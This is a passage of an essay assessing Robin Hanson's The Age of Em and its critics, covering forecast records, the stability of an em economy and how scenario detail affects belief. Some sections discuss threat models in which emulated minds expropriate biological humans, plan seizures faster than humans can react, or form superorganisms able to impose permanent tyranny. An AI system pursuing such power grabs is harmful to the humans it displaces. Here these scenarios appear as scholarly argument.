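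Rajaniemi's novels therefore count mainly against one of Hanson's premises, that nobody can do much to redesign a mind. They are weaker evidence that social scientists can't work out what follows from a premise. One could read them as the same exercise as Hanson's, with the premise about minds reversed. Hanson says Rajaniemi likes The Age of Em and wrote an endorsement for it, so Rajaniemi may not see the two futures as opposites either.

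### Cowen's doubts

Farrell's post begins by agreeing with Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason. A reader had asked Cowen whether the em world would happen, and he said no in *Do I think Robin Hanson’s “Age of Em” actually will happen?* (2016), on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen calls the book stimulating and wonderful but thinks people shouldn't read it as a prediction. His reasons are about whether ems will ever exist, and he admits that he is deferring to other people's judgement.

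The neuroscientists Cowen knows have never mentioned a future with ems to him, and their profession seems unconvinced. People who predict it claim expertise in several neighbouring fields, but Cowen doesn't think breadth leads to truth unless it persuades the specialists. Marginal Revolution quotes Hanson's reply that Cowen "has spent too much time around media pundits" if he expects a buzz about events centuries away. Hanson appears to accept neuroscientists' authority mainly on how hard it is to scan and model brain cells, judging by comments that quote his posts on Overcoming Bias. He also thinks academics avoid opinions they can't support with academic evidence. One reader pointed out that Daniel Levitin, a neuroscientist whom Cowen had cited, did expect ems, but later than Hanson did.

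People's silence about an idea is weak evidence against it when they have no professional reason to discuss it. But Hanson's explanation for the silence would fit almost any neglected idea, including bad ones, so it can't count in favour of this one.

Cowen also notices that believers in ems share an early love of science fiction. According to RealClearBooks' *Reification & Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi have since made a similar point in a paper that traces today's debates about AI in general to the science fiction of the 1990s, above all to Vernor Vinge. Hanson published his first essay on uploads in 1994, so he fits the pattern, but where an idea came from is weak evidence of whether it is true.

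Cowen's remaining argument is about prices, and it should worry Hanson more because he trusts markets. If investors expected an em economy, Cowen would expect to see signs of it in the prices of energy firms or 100-year bonds, and he sees none. Suppose a 100-year bond costs 100 and pays 4 a year, with interest rates at 4 per cent. The payments in the first 50 years account for about 86 of the 100. If ems arrived in year 50 and made all later payments worthless, the bond would be worth 14 per cent less. Investors who gave that a one in ten chance would pay only 1.4 per cent less for the bond today, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. If they thought ems had an even chance of arriving within 20 years, the price would fall by at least 23 per cent. Calm bond markets in 2016 were therefore good evidence that investors didn't expect ems soon, but almost no evidence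 about whether they saw a modest chance of ems late in the century.

### The record of past forecasts

Hanson also has a direct answer to people who call the future unforeseeable, which is that forecasters have sometimes foreseen it. Alexander quotes his evidence in the Slate Star Codex review. The tidiest example, which Hanson takes from Nagy and colleagues, is the cost of devices such as batteries and solar cells. It tends to follow a power law:

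cost = a × (total number produced)^−b

Here *a* and *b* are constants, so each doubling of the total cuts the cost by the same percentage. If that cut were 20 per cent (an invented figure), ten doublings would reduce the cost to about 11 per cent of its original level.

Hanson's other evidence comes from scoring old predictions. Charbonneau and colleagues collected a thousand published technology forecasts and compared the predicted date of each milestone with the actual one. Albright scored *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Hanson also thinks that Watkins's predictions of 1900 got much of the basic character of life in 2000 right. Alexander reviewed those predictions himself.

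| Forecasts | Subject | Years ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charbonneau's collection | Dates of technical milestones | 10 to 25 for the long-range group | Significantly better than random |
| Kahn and Wiener | Population | 33 | Accurate |
| Kahn and Wiener | Computers and communication | 33 | 80 per cent correct |
| Kahn and Wiener | Other technology | 33 | 50 per cent correct |
| Watkins | Devices and daily life | 100 | 8 of 28 at least partly correct |

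Alexander thinks Hanson overstates his case. Apart from Watkins, these forecasters looked only about 10 to 30 years ahead, and they mostly predicted simple numbers. Only Watkins attempted anything like Hanson's picture of a whole society. He did best with devices slightly beyond those of his day, such as telephones that could call anywhere and cameras that could send pictures across the world. He did much worse on how people would live, expecting cities with no street-level traffic, suburbs so dominant that building city blocks would be illegal, and a public that regarded anyone unable to walk ten miles as a weakling.

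Any such score depends on how generous the judge is. Watkins predicted that shops would deliver purchases by pneumatic tube. Shops do deliver purchases, though not by tube. Counting this prediction as correct would raise his score from 29 per cent to 32. "Better than random" is also a low standard for dates, since a forecaster could meet it with only a rough sense of which inventions are close.

So the record supports forecasts of quantities and devices, at least over a few decades, but most of *The Age of Em* is about social life. Another comment under Farrell's post gives an example of the difference. Engineers completed the first fully automated underground line in 1967, yet in 2016 most of the world's underground lines still weren't fully automated. Someone who had correctly predicted the driverless train could easily have been wrong about what would happen to drivers' jobs.

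Hanson's closest example of a successful social forecast comes from his own work on Xanadu, a project to link documents by computer. He took part from 1984 to 1993 and says the participants correctly anticipated many key aspects of the World Wide Web. That may well be true, but he is recalling the successes of a group he belonged to. To judge how well the group forecast, one would need the full list of what they expected, including whatever never happened.

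The largest study that Gardner and Tetlock describe is less encouraging. Tetlock gathered about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and other experts about inflation, elections, war in Korea and similar subjects. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all the experts. Experts who drew on many tools and admitted doubt, whom Tetlock calls foxes, did modestly better than chance, while the hedgehogs, who applied one big idea everywhere, did worse than chance.

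Hanson could call these questions social weather, since he doesn't forecast any election. He borrows from many fields and states his odds, as a fox would, and he predicts more of the same where he sees no reason for change. But his analysis is mostly qualitative, while the best performers in the study were formal models. Gardner and Tetlock also conclude that people with a doctorate or a professorship forecast hardly more accurately than an attentive newspaper reader. That weakens Hanson's request that critics judge him by how well he applies accepted academic theory, because professors can agree on a theory that doesn't forecast well.

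### Musgrave's case for trying

Musgrave accepts that nobody alive today will be able to check Hanson's predictions, but still thinks social scientists should do more work like this. He observes that universities have history departments but no departments of the future, even though almost all of us will live in the future. He describes the book as a bet that much of social science is as universal as physics, so that commodity markets in *Star Trek*'s Klingon Empire would work as they did in Babylon. Supporters of a theory who try to apply it to ems have to say which parts would hold for any large group of agents and which depend on our being animals that evolved on Earth.

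This is a good reason to write such books even if Farrell is right, because the exercise can improve a theory even when the forecast fails. It doesn't give readers a reason to believe the forecast, and Musgrave himself disputes a large part of it. He thinks the book is much too optimistic about violence, and notes that its longest description of war is two and a half pages. Two clans that disagree over money can split it instead of fighting. Status, loyalty and the ownership of a valuable design are harder to split, and Musgrave thinks ems would care a great deal about all of these, which he expects to make war more likely. War could produce central authorities with the power to coerce, and Hanson would then need an account of the state.

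Selecting or editing ems to be peaceful might not solve this. Musgrave argues that a single predatory em that could copy itself might disrupt an entire population of very cooperative ems. The others would have to adapt, and em society might end up divided into peaceful and predatory types.

Musgrave and Hanson start from the same technology and both use respectable theory, but Musgrave arrives at war and government, while Hanson arrives at firms and markets. If the result depends this much on which theories an author knows best, one author's baseline can't show what social science as a whole implies.

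### A record that would count

Researchers could test for that without waiting for ems. Anthropologists and historians have described hundreds of societies, most of them unfamiliar to most social scientists. Separate teams of economists, political scientists and anthropologists could each receive a short account of one such society's crops, population density, weapons and travel costs, without its name. They would then use standard theory to predict its marriage rules, laws, religion and wars. The answers are already known, so the test might take a few months. To pass, the teams would have to agree with one another reasonably often and do better than someone who guessed that the society was like its neighbours.

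But these societies all consist of people with ordinary bodies, and scholars built some of their theories from the same records. A fuller test would use conditional forecasts about technologies that are still spreading. In 2026 a team might predict what cheap driverless cars would do over 20 years to the size of cities, the length of commutes and the age at which people leave home. These change fairly slowly, like the variables Tetlock and colleagues (2023) chose for their study of long-range forecasts in world politics. The team would have to publish every prediction in advance, including the dull ones, and let strangers score them without knowing who had made them.

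The judges should score forecasts of quantities, devices and social life separately, because a good average could hide failure on social life, which matters most here. If forecasts of social life beat simple extrapolation across several technologies, readers would have a reason to take Hanson's chapters on em families and politics seriously. If only the forecasts of quantities did well, readers could still accept his argument about wages but treat those chapters much as Farrell does, as a picture of one society that might exist.

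## Whether the em era would stay as described

A forecast of em society could be right in the first month and wrong by the sixth. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by the calendar, and he told Horgan that it ends when the economy changes again. That definition almost guarantees that the era will be stable, because any big enough change would end it. Estimating how long the wages, minds and property rights he describes would last requires a separate argument.

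### Growing without changing

If output doubles every month, it multiplies over one year and over two years by

2¹² = 4,096 and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216

A kilo-em lives through a thousand years in the first case and two thousand in the second. The economy grows by about 0.8 per cent per year of that em's experience, compared with nearly 5 per cent a year for ours.

The larger figure goes well beyond Hanson's own precedents. He estimates in his *Introduction* that the economy doubled only seven to ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. The em economy would double ten times in ten months, so a two-year em era would contain more than twice as many doublings as any earlier era.

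A society can grow without changing much if its ems, hardware, cooling pipes and output all double together, so that each em has as much hardware as before. Hanson also expects the em economy to grow more by adding ems than by innovation, and adding workers of the same kind changes a society less than a stream of inventions would.

Land doesn't double, however. If an em's hardware keeps taking up the same room, a city with 4,096 times as many ems has to be 16 times as long, wide and tall. A cube-shaped city one kilometre across would be 16 kilometres across after a year, slightly more than the distance at which kilo-ems can meet without a lag. After two years it would be 256 kilometres across and reach into space. Ems could pack hardware more tightly or build more cities, but if they needed many more, the em world would no longer consist of a few giant cities.

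Heat is a harder limit. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts. If the em economy started at today's energy use, doubled every month and needed the same energy for each unit of output, it would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun after 13 months, and about 2,000 times as much after two years. Hanson expects ems to use reversible hardware, which avoids much of the heat of ordinary computing by undoing its steps instead of erasing the results. Such hardware wastes less energy the slower it runs, so a shortage of cooling would favour slower ems. Slower ems could meet over longer distances and would live through fewer subjective years before the era ended.

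Low pay depends on nobody restricting copying. If a ruler froze the number of ems for a month while factories doubled the hardware, rents would fall and pay would rise above subsistence. For a kilo-em, that month would last 83 years, or most of a career. Hanson assumes that no government can restrict copying worldwide. Yet he thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among ems than among humans, because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and put spurs in the posts that need the most trust.

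In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson looks for changes within the em era. He notes that each past era had a major cycle, such as the rise and fall of empires, lasting about a third of its doubling time. For ems that would be about a week, which a kilo-em would experience as 19 years. Roughly midway through each era, people also gained new ways to calculate and communicate. Foragers acquired reasoning and language, farmers writing and mathematics, and industrial societies computers and electronic communication. These advances did not change the growth rate but made the next era possible. For ems he suggests a better language for expressing brain states, or a more elaborate kind of prediction market, though he calls this crude speculation from three data points. A language for brain states would help ems understand their own minds, but the book assumes that nobody understands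 minds well enough to redesign them.

### The ethnographic present

Anthropologists call writing that leaves out this sort of change the *ethnographic present*. An author using it writes that a people marry their cousins or fear the forest, as though they always had and always would. Johannes Fabian attacked the habit in *Time and the Other* (1983), arguing that ethnographers live in the same time as the people they talk to but write about them as if they lived in another, usually earlier, time.

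Hanson has no informants, so he can't be criticized for denying that they live in the same time as he does, but he can be criticized for leaving out dates. He writes that ems are religious, married and law-abiding, but he seldom says in which month. For a kilo-em, the first month and the twelfth are more than 900 subjective years apart, about as far as the Crusades are from us. Few readers would trust a single present-tense chapter to describe European family life over that whole period.

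The present tense suits some subjects better than others. Most farmers lived in villages on little more than subsistence for thousands of years, so a general statement about their incomes is reasonable, but one about their gods would be useless. Hanson's claims about em pay may be equally durable, but he needs to say when in the era his claims about em religion and politics would hold. The book has very little about em wars, revolutions or discoveries, although in 1994 Hanson expected fast uploads to write the history of their era and remarked that history records such events but "cares little about how many times the earth spins".

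### Improving the workers

Scott Alexander thinks competition would soon turn the em world into something no longer human. In his Slate Star Codex review he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother gets a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its people with robots and algorithms, because each replacement raises profits. Eventually it sells only to other automated companies, whose trucks carry raw materials to still more of them. Alexander calls this an *ascended economy*, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land. It would grow, build and perhaps conquer other planets without benefiting anyone.

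Employers could reach the same result with ems by keeping the worker and removing any trait that isn't profitable. Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality with a tweak, perhaps one they can switch on and off. Alexander expects this "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em". He also expects permanent stimulants. Today's drugs can harm the body and cause addiction, but an em has no body, a tweak could act on a single region of the brain, and a firm could replace a damaged em from a backup. He worries most about control of an em's reward centres, the parts of the brain that make an activity feel worth doing. An employer with that control could make the em want nothing except its current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and one of automated companies.

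He later partly withdrew the idea that an economy could serve nobody. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* he imagines two firms that trade steel and mining robots with each other. They could expand forever without any other customer, but nobody has a reason to set them up. The first companies sell to people and the next ones sell to those companies, so every chain should lead back to a person unless a loop forms by accident. Small errors could still add up along the chain. If each company met 99 per cent of its customer's real needs (an invented figure), a supplier a hundred steps away would serve only about 37 per cent of what the person at the end wanted.

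Alexander adds that such an economy "probably wouldn't be so bad for the first couple of years". Hanson's era would be over by then. But Alexander was imagining an economy without human-like ems, and in two calendar years, kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, would have two thousand subjective years in which to change. Ems would be the main customers of their own economy, since most of its output would go to keeping them running. Whether the economy benefits anyone therefore depends largely on how much of their lives remains after the tweaks.

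Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argues that these habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. His examples are breaks, mind-wandering, and love and sex, which help people form relationships. He also points to Alexander himself, who works full time as a psychiatrist and still writes long essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to keep Alexander on task would make him more productive, and thinks an em economy would want many copies of him pretty much as he is. He claims this only for the early em era and offers no assurance about the long term.

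One of Hanson's readers objected that whoever improved a single em could capture a whole industry. If researchers altered an em to do the same work with 10 per cent less computing, employers would prefer its copies to any rival. If the copies paid the researchers 5 per cent of their wages, the researchers would collect 5 per cent of the industry's pay until somebody made a better em.

Even a much smaller gain would justify many failed experiments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clan has a billion working copies and a tweak raises their output by 1 per cent. The tweak adds the equivalent of 10 million em-years of work every subjective year. Testing a tweak on a thousand copies for a subjective year uses a thousand em-years, so one success would make up for 10,000 trials in its first year. At kilo-em speed, each trial takes less than nine hours of objective time. A 20-year trial, long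 enough to catch a tweak that slowly ruins an em's judgement or friendships, takes about a week.

There would be plenty of researchers too. A billion kilo-ems live a trillion subjective years in one calendar year. If one in a thousand of them studied em minds, they would do a billion years of research in that time. The world's roughly nine million researchers would need more than a century to do as much. Hanson's premise that nobody can do much to redesign a mind is plausible when the first ems appear, but it would have to remain true after all that research. He does expect some change, including a good part of what Alexander fears. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human ability but may lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, while the features that support social life last longest.

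Hanson's reply also fits badly with his account of spurs. A copy that works for an hour and then ends doesn't need a break and has no time for friendship. Its employer could copy a rested em that has a full life and switch off everything in the copy that doesn't help with the task. Most ems at any moment are spurs, so most could be reduced in this way while the long-lived minority stayed much as Hanson describes.

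An hour of complete absorption isn't obviously a bad life, and Hanson is right that we admire people who work that way. The reward switch is harder to accept, and his reply doesn't address it. An em whose employer controls what it enjoys would approve of any life, so its approval couldn't show that the life was good. Hanson makes a good case that the first ems would resemble people, but Alexander's case about the later months is stronger than Hanson's.

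### Minds without value

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had already described two ways competition among uploads could remove what we value. In one, uploads hire specialised mental modules to handle arithmetic, language and finally decisions about their own lives. Those who still do these things themselves, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, lose out. The resulting society could be immensely productive with nobody conscious in it. In the other, workers stay conscious but spend all their time on drab, repetitive tasks, because humour, love and art no longer help anyone compete.

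Bostrom argues only that past progress gives no assurance against either outcome, and he doesn't predict them. He considers whether competition would preserve jokes and music because people use them to show off their qualities, but points out that uploads don't need sex to reproduce and that an auditor could inspect a mind directly. He also grants that mental modules might work well only in roughly human-sized sets. His first outcome requires somebody who can take a mind apart, which Hanson rules out for the early em era, but the second could come from selection alone.

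Selection could act faster than the growth of the economy suggests. A lineage of ems that doubled a fifth more often than the rest would go from 1 per cent of the population to only about 5 per cent in a year. But ems rent their hardware, and when pay barely covers the rent, a lineage that works 1 per cent better can outbid other ems for their machines instead of waiting for factories to build more.

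Bostrom thinks that if this kind of drift is the default, only a *singleton* could stop it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a government or a stable alliance. If only one country taxed drudgery, it would fall behind its rivals. Hanson's baseline has no singleton, so nobody in it could stop the drift once it began.

### Copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applies a similar argument to *superorganisms*, groups of related copies who are willing to end for the sake of the group. These groups can use each member only when it is most productive, run risky experiments on themselves, and limit their own numbers to keep prices up. Shulman expects them to dominate an unregulated market.

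Superorganisms could also make war more likely. Suppose one power can destroy another by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. That threat might not deter a superorganism as it would ordinary individuals facing a 90 per cent chance of death, because the superorganism would see the losses as copies to replace, which it does every day.

The same loyalty could keep a society from changing. A superorganism can replace each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state, so its values never drift. It could supply a police officer for every resident, all with the same convictions, and two superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Shulman thinks this could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny. Either might be more stable than Hanson's competing clans, but it would not be the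 lightly regulated world he describes.

Hanson answers in another blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, and that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. A group that keeps returning to one saved em loses what that em's copies learned in different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge the copies. Property, contracts and trade would give most of the same benefits more cheaply, especially since an em can agree to the terms of its life before anyone creates it.

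This is a good answer to the idea that one set of values would spread through the whole economy, but it is less convincing about government. A police force needs new ideas less than a software firm does, so repeated resets would harm it less. A group that controlled the police also wouldn't need the rest of society to share its values.

### The risk to biological humans

Hanson hopes ems will treat biological humans as we treat retirees. We don't kill retirees for their savings, partly because that would threaten laws everyone relies on and partly because we have ties to them. Slow em retirees would have savings to protect as well. Caplan finds this far too comforting if ems are as human as Hanson says. On Econlib he supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of taking humans' property, and gets a chance of around 40 per cent in a single human year. The chance over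 *n* generations is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

Caplan doesn't state *n*, but his answer requires about 102 generations a year. For kilo-ems, each generation would then last just under ten subjective years. That is short, and longer generations would give lower risks.

| Length of a generation for a kilo-em | Generations per calendar year | Risk after one year | Risk after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 years | 102 | 40% | 64% |
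| 25 years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 years (a full career) | 10 | 5% | 10% |

But a 0.5 per cent risk of expropriation per generation is not pessimistic. With 25-year generations, it means one expropriation every 5,000 years on average, and very few legal systems have protected the same class of owners for even 500 years.

The formula also assumes that every generation brings a fresh risk of the same size, and Caplan needs a reason to think so. Suppose instead that there is a 95 per cent chance that em institutions protect humans completely, and a 5 per cent chance that they are weak enough to give a 10 per cent risk per generation. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 per cent, but the total cannot exceed 5 per cent, however many generations follow.

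He gives one in another Econlib post (2016), where he expects the risk to rise. He argues that within a few generations ems would develop a separate identity and social network, while a small number of humans owned most of the wealth and contributed nothing. Hanson's 1994 essay supports him. In it, Hanson explains that short people don't rise up and kill tall people because some of their best friends are tall, and because blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson advised integrating uploads as fully as possible. In the book, however, humans live far from the em cities, and a kilo-em would wait nearly 17 subjective minutes for each second a human took to reply. Few friendships would survive that distance and delay. Kilo-ems could also spend a subjective month planning a seizure in 43 minutes of human time, before most humans had heard of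 it.

Ems might become less tempted to take human wealth over time. If human wealth doubled ten times in a year while the economy doubled twelve times, the human share would fall to a quarter of what it had been, and ems would have proportionately less to gain by taking it.

Hanson answered, in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He had written of "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry, and he could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan replied by asking whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's distinction describes his wording accurately, but it doesn't answer that question. His baseline keeps humans safe and rich throughout the era, and readers need some estimate of the risk to judge whether that belongs in a baseline. (Caplan isn't worried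 himself, because he expects employers to copy docile people.)

### How to tell whether the era is stable

Researchers could test some of this before any em exists by simulating an em economy in which land and cooling are limited, rulers sometimes restrict copying, and clans sometimes find tweaks that raise output. They could then count how many times the economy doubles before pay, leisure or human property moves outside Hanson's range. The result would depend heavily on how often clans find useful tweaks. Long trials of stimulants in demanding jobs would help estimate this by showing whether people who concentrate harder for years achieve more than their colleagues or start to miss things.

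Ems could run a much better test. Hanson thinks they could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, which would record in detail how workers thought in every month of the era. In the twelfth month, a clan could restore an unmodified em from the first month, give it time to retrain, and let it compete for work. If it could pay for its own hardware, then ordinary human minds could still earn a living after 900 subjective years of competition. If it could survive only on charity, Alexander would have been right about the direction of change. The clan could also show the restored em how its successors live and ask whether it would want to join them, and they would know that nobody had altered its mind to make it say yes.

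## Whether the book claims to know too much

Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, so nobody can fairly accuse him of claiming certainty. Alexander accepts that these odds are modest but finds it strange that Hanson then spends two pages on what swear words the far future might use. He adds that Hanson describes the pipes that cool a building and the romantic lives of our descendants in nearly the same tone. Readers therefore get little help in telling a solid inference from a guess.

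McCluskey was often tempted to call Hanson overconfident too, but decided that Hanson admits uncertainty better than most authors and that many more caveats would have become annoying. He does complain that Hanson gives democracy less than twice the space he gives swear words, and he would have cut some minor predictions to make room for restating the important ones. Wages are a good example, because readers learn more about an em's life from its wages than from its swear words. The book left McCluskey unsure how far above subsistence wages would be. Hanson replied under the review that he should have been clearer and would guess 10 per cent, which would let an em spend about an eleventh of its income freely.

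Caplan objects to particular claims. On the day the book came out, he praised its strengths in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, above all the argument about wages, but he also found "overconfident claims that range from speculative to insane". He presumably counts the monthly doubling of the economy among the insane ones.

Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, called its confidence "both impressive and quite peculiar" and its future horrific for everyone involved. Hanson replies in *Guardian on Age of Em* that he doesn't mind people disliking the em world if they understand it, but that dislike of the world seems to have become dislike of the analysis. He also says that Poole hints at many errors without naming one. Hanson is right that a horrible future can still be likely. But Poole makes one specific argument. He would take an offer to upload his mind and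 destroy his body as a threat of murder. The first ems will have human minds, so they may feel the same way, and then many of the customs Hanson predicts would never develop. Hanson replies that only a few people out of billions need to be willing. That is enough to get ems started, but it makes the customs depend on the attitudes of those few.

Poole also wrote that ems would "probably" invent true AI within a year or two, and Hanson pointed out that he had given this only as one possibility. Nikola Danaylov (2016), who interviewed Hanson for Singularity Weblog, made the opposite mistake. He hopes the em world is as unlikely as Hanson's estimate of 1 in 1,000, but that estimate is for the scenario coming true in every detail. Stating the odds once evidently didn't keep these two readers from misjudging how confident Hanson was. He could have put a rough percentage beside each important claim,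 which would have taken much less space than the caveats McCluskey didn't want.

Baum and Sandberg worry less about the book's confidence because they would use the book differently. Baum recommends it as a starting point for studying uploading, and says other authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topics. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg describes the scenario as a vivid prototype somewhere in the middle of the possible futures, which critics can modify wherever they dispute a claim. Hanson takes a similar view in his reply to Alexander, where he claims expertise in what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge change, but less expertise in how likely or valuable that change would be.

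A baseline can be improbable and still be useful in this way, but it has to be close enough to the real future that a reader can correct it one piece at a time. Whether a reader can do that depends on how the baseline's errors are related.

### A hundred claims

Suppose a forecast contains 100 independent claims, each 90 per cent likely. The chance that all of them are true is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

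or about 1 in 38,000. Yet on average 90 will be true, and the number will nearly always fall between 84 and 96.

Hanson's claims aren't independent, however. He says he seldom builds one detail on another, which avoids long chains of inference, but many details can still rest on the same assumption. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson infers that em firms will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because copying makes rare skills as plentiful as common ones. This inference doesn't depend on his claims about clans or rest breaks, but all of them would fail if copying an em turned out to be slow or expensive.

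To see what this does to the odds, suppose that one assumption supports all 100 claims and has a 90 per cent chance of holding. If it holds, each claim is 97 per cent likely. If it fails, each is only 27 per cent likely. (All these figures are invented.) The overall chance for any one claim is still

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90

so a critic who looked at the claims one at a time would notice no difference. The last column of the table gives the extreme case, in which the claims are all true or all false.

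| | Independent claims | One shared assumption | All true or all false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number true | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that all 100 are true | 1 in 38,000 | about 1 in 23 | 9 in 10 |
| Chance that fewer than half are true | almost none | about 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying the odds as if the claims were independent is thus unfair to Hanson, because a shared assumption makes complete success far more likely. But the shared assumption also creates a one in ten chance that most of the book is wrong. Hanson asks critics to average their ratings over hundreds of claims, but that average would be 90 in every column. Caplan's five-page test shows how claims can fail together, since two-thirds of his rejections came from a single disagreement about which people employers would copy.

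Hanson partly deals with the problem by making his forecast conditional. His 30 per cent figure applies only if the key assumptions he lists hold. It still includes the risk that his other assumptions fail, such as the one Caplan disputes.

The listed assumptions can also fail together. McCluskey points out that Hanson has similar reasons for expecting AI built from scratch to come late and ems to be hard to redesign. Both expectations follow from the belief that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand. If each had an even chance of being right, both would hold 25 per cent of the time if they were unrelated, and 50 per cent of the time if they depended entirely on that belief. In the second case, a single discovery about how minds work could disprove both. McCluskey adds that even a small error about how far engineers can adjust a brain might matter a great deal, because somebody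 might improve an emulated bonobo until it was cleverer than any human. Sandberg recommends varying the assumptions by plausible amounts to see how robust the scenario is, which would also show which claims fail together.

### Whether detail makes people believe more

Shared assumptions affect how likely the scenario is, while detail may affect how likely it seems to readers. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 245 students in Canada to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. An earthquake is only one possible cause, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. But the average estimate was 2.2 per cent for any such flood and 3.1 per cent for one caused by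 an earthquake.

They repeated the experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent. The estimate for a large fall in American oil consumption was 0.22 per cent on its own and 0.36 per cent when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in prices.

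Each person in these experiments saw only one version, so nobody openly contradicted themselves. Hanson's readers likewise see the detailed future without a bare version to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but can be highly misleading as the main way to judge how probable it is. That supports how Baum and Sandberg use the book.

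People seem to go wrong more often when one detail helps to explain another. In another of their problems, 58 per cent of students thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy*, found more errors when they made the added detail relevant. *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence* (2019) proposes that people respond to how well the details fit together.

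This is awkward for Hanson because he aims for a self-consistent scenario. He has to, since an inconsistent one couldn't happen. But a great many consistent futures are possible, and readers may take the neat fit between low pay, hard work and em religion as evidence that this one will happen.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated a later experiment with 1,032 people, using two personality sketches. People who read Linda's description judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but the same error didn't appear with a man called James. Careful thought may also help. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (2025), asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors in social judgements, though not in an objective probability task. Hanson usually gives a reason for each inference, so a reader who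 stops to examine the reasons may be less at risk than one who simply enjoys the scenario.

Tetlock's scenario exercises are closer to what Hanson does, because the participants were experts thinking about whole countries. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the one on whether Canada would break up. Asked the simple question, the experts gave probabilities that added up to 1, as they should. When they judged a set of more specific futures, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bad feeling, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. Foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than hedgehogs, did worst, with a total of 2.09. Even with the probabilities scaled back down to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

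Caplan discusses the same research in his post *Mind Wide Open*. He reports that the exercises, on Canada and the Japanese economy, led people to raise their estimates for events that didn't happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. So readers who know a great deal about brain emulation may still find a detailed book about it too convincing.

Tetlock's experts at least considered several futures, and anyone who added up their probabilities could see that something had gone wrong. A reader of *The Age of Em* gets no such warning. Someone who raises their estimate of the em era's chances from 10 to 20 per cent ought to lower the chance of everything else from 90 to 80, but the book describes only one future, so nothing prompts them to do it. More scenarios wouldn't necessarily fix this. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand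 and a stock index under a best or worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts, although seeing it should have made no difference.

Baum suggested that a more story-like structure might reduce some biases. He cites *Framing Effects in Narrative and Non‐Narrative Risk Messages* (Steinhardt and Shapiro, 2015), a study of framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss. In one of its three experiments, a framing effect appeared in an ordinary decision problem but not when people read the same situation as a narrative. That supports Baum's suggestion, but it doesn't show that a story makes people less likely to overrate a detailed future. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) note in *The narrative bias revisited* that a story about a single case can itself bias people's judgement of a risk, even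 when they also have the relevant statistics.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) directly compared stories with a report. The experiment gave 1,654 American parents two climate futures for 2050, one good and one bad. Some read a plain report, some a letter from a person living in 2050, and some a letter that appeared to come from their own grown-up child. The letters increased concern for future people but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. They also made the good future seem less likely.

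That last result was exploratory, and the groups may not be fully comparable. The analysis included only parents who had read both futures, which left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. The result still doesn't support the idea that leaving out a story makes readers more sceptical, since the good future was more believable in the plain report.

None of these studies used a book-length scenario whose author states the odds. They suggest that Hanson's detail probably makes his future seem more likely than it is, though they don't show by how much. Turning the book into a novel would be unlikely to help. Moving the account of how the em world arises to the beginning, as Baum also wanted, seems more useful because readers would see the doubtful steps before details such as the cooling pipes.

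### What the description leaves out

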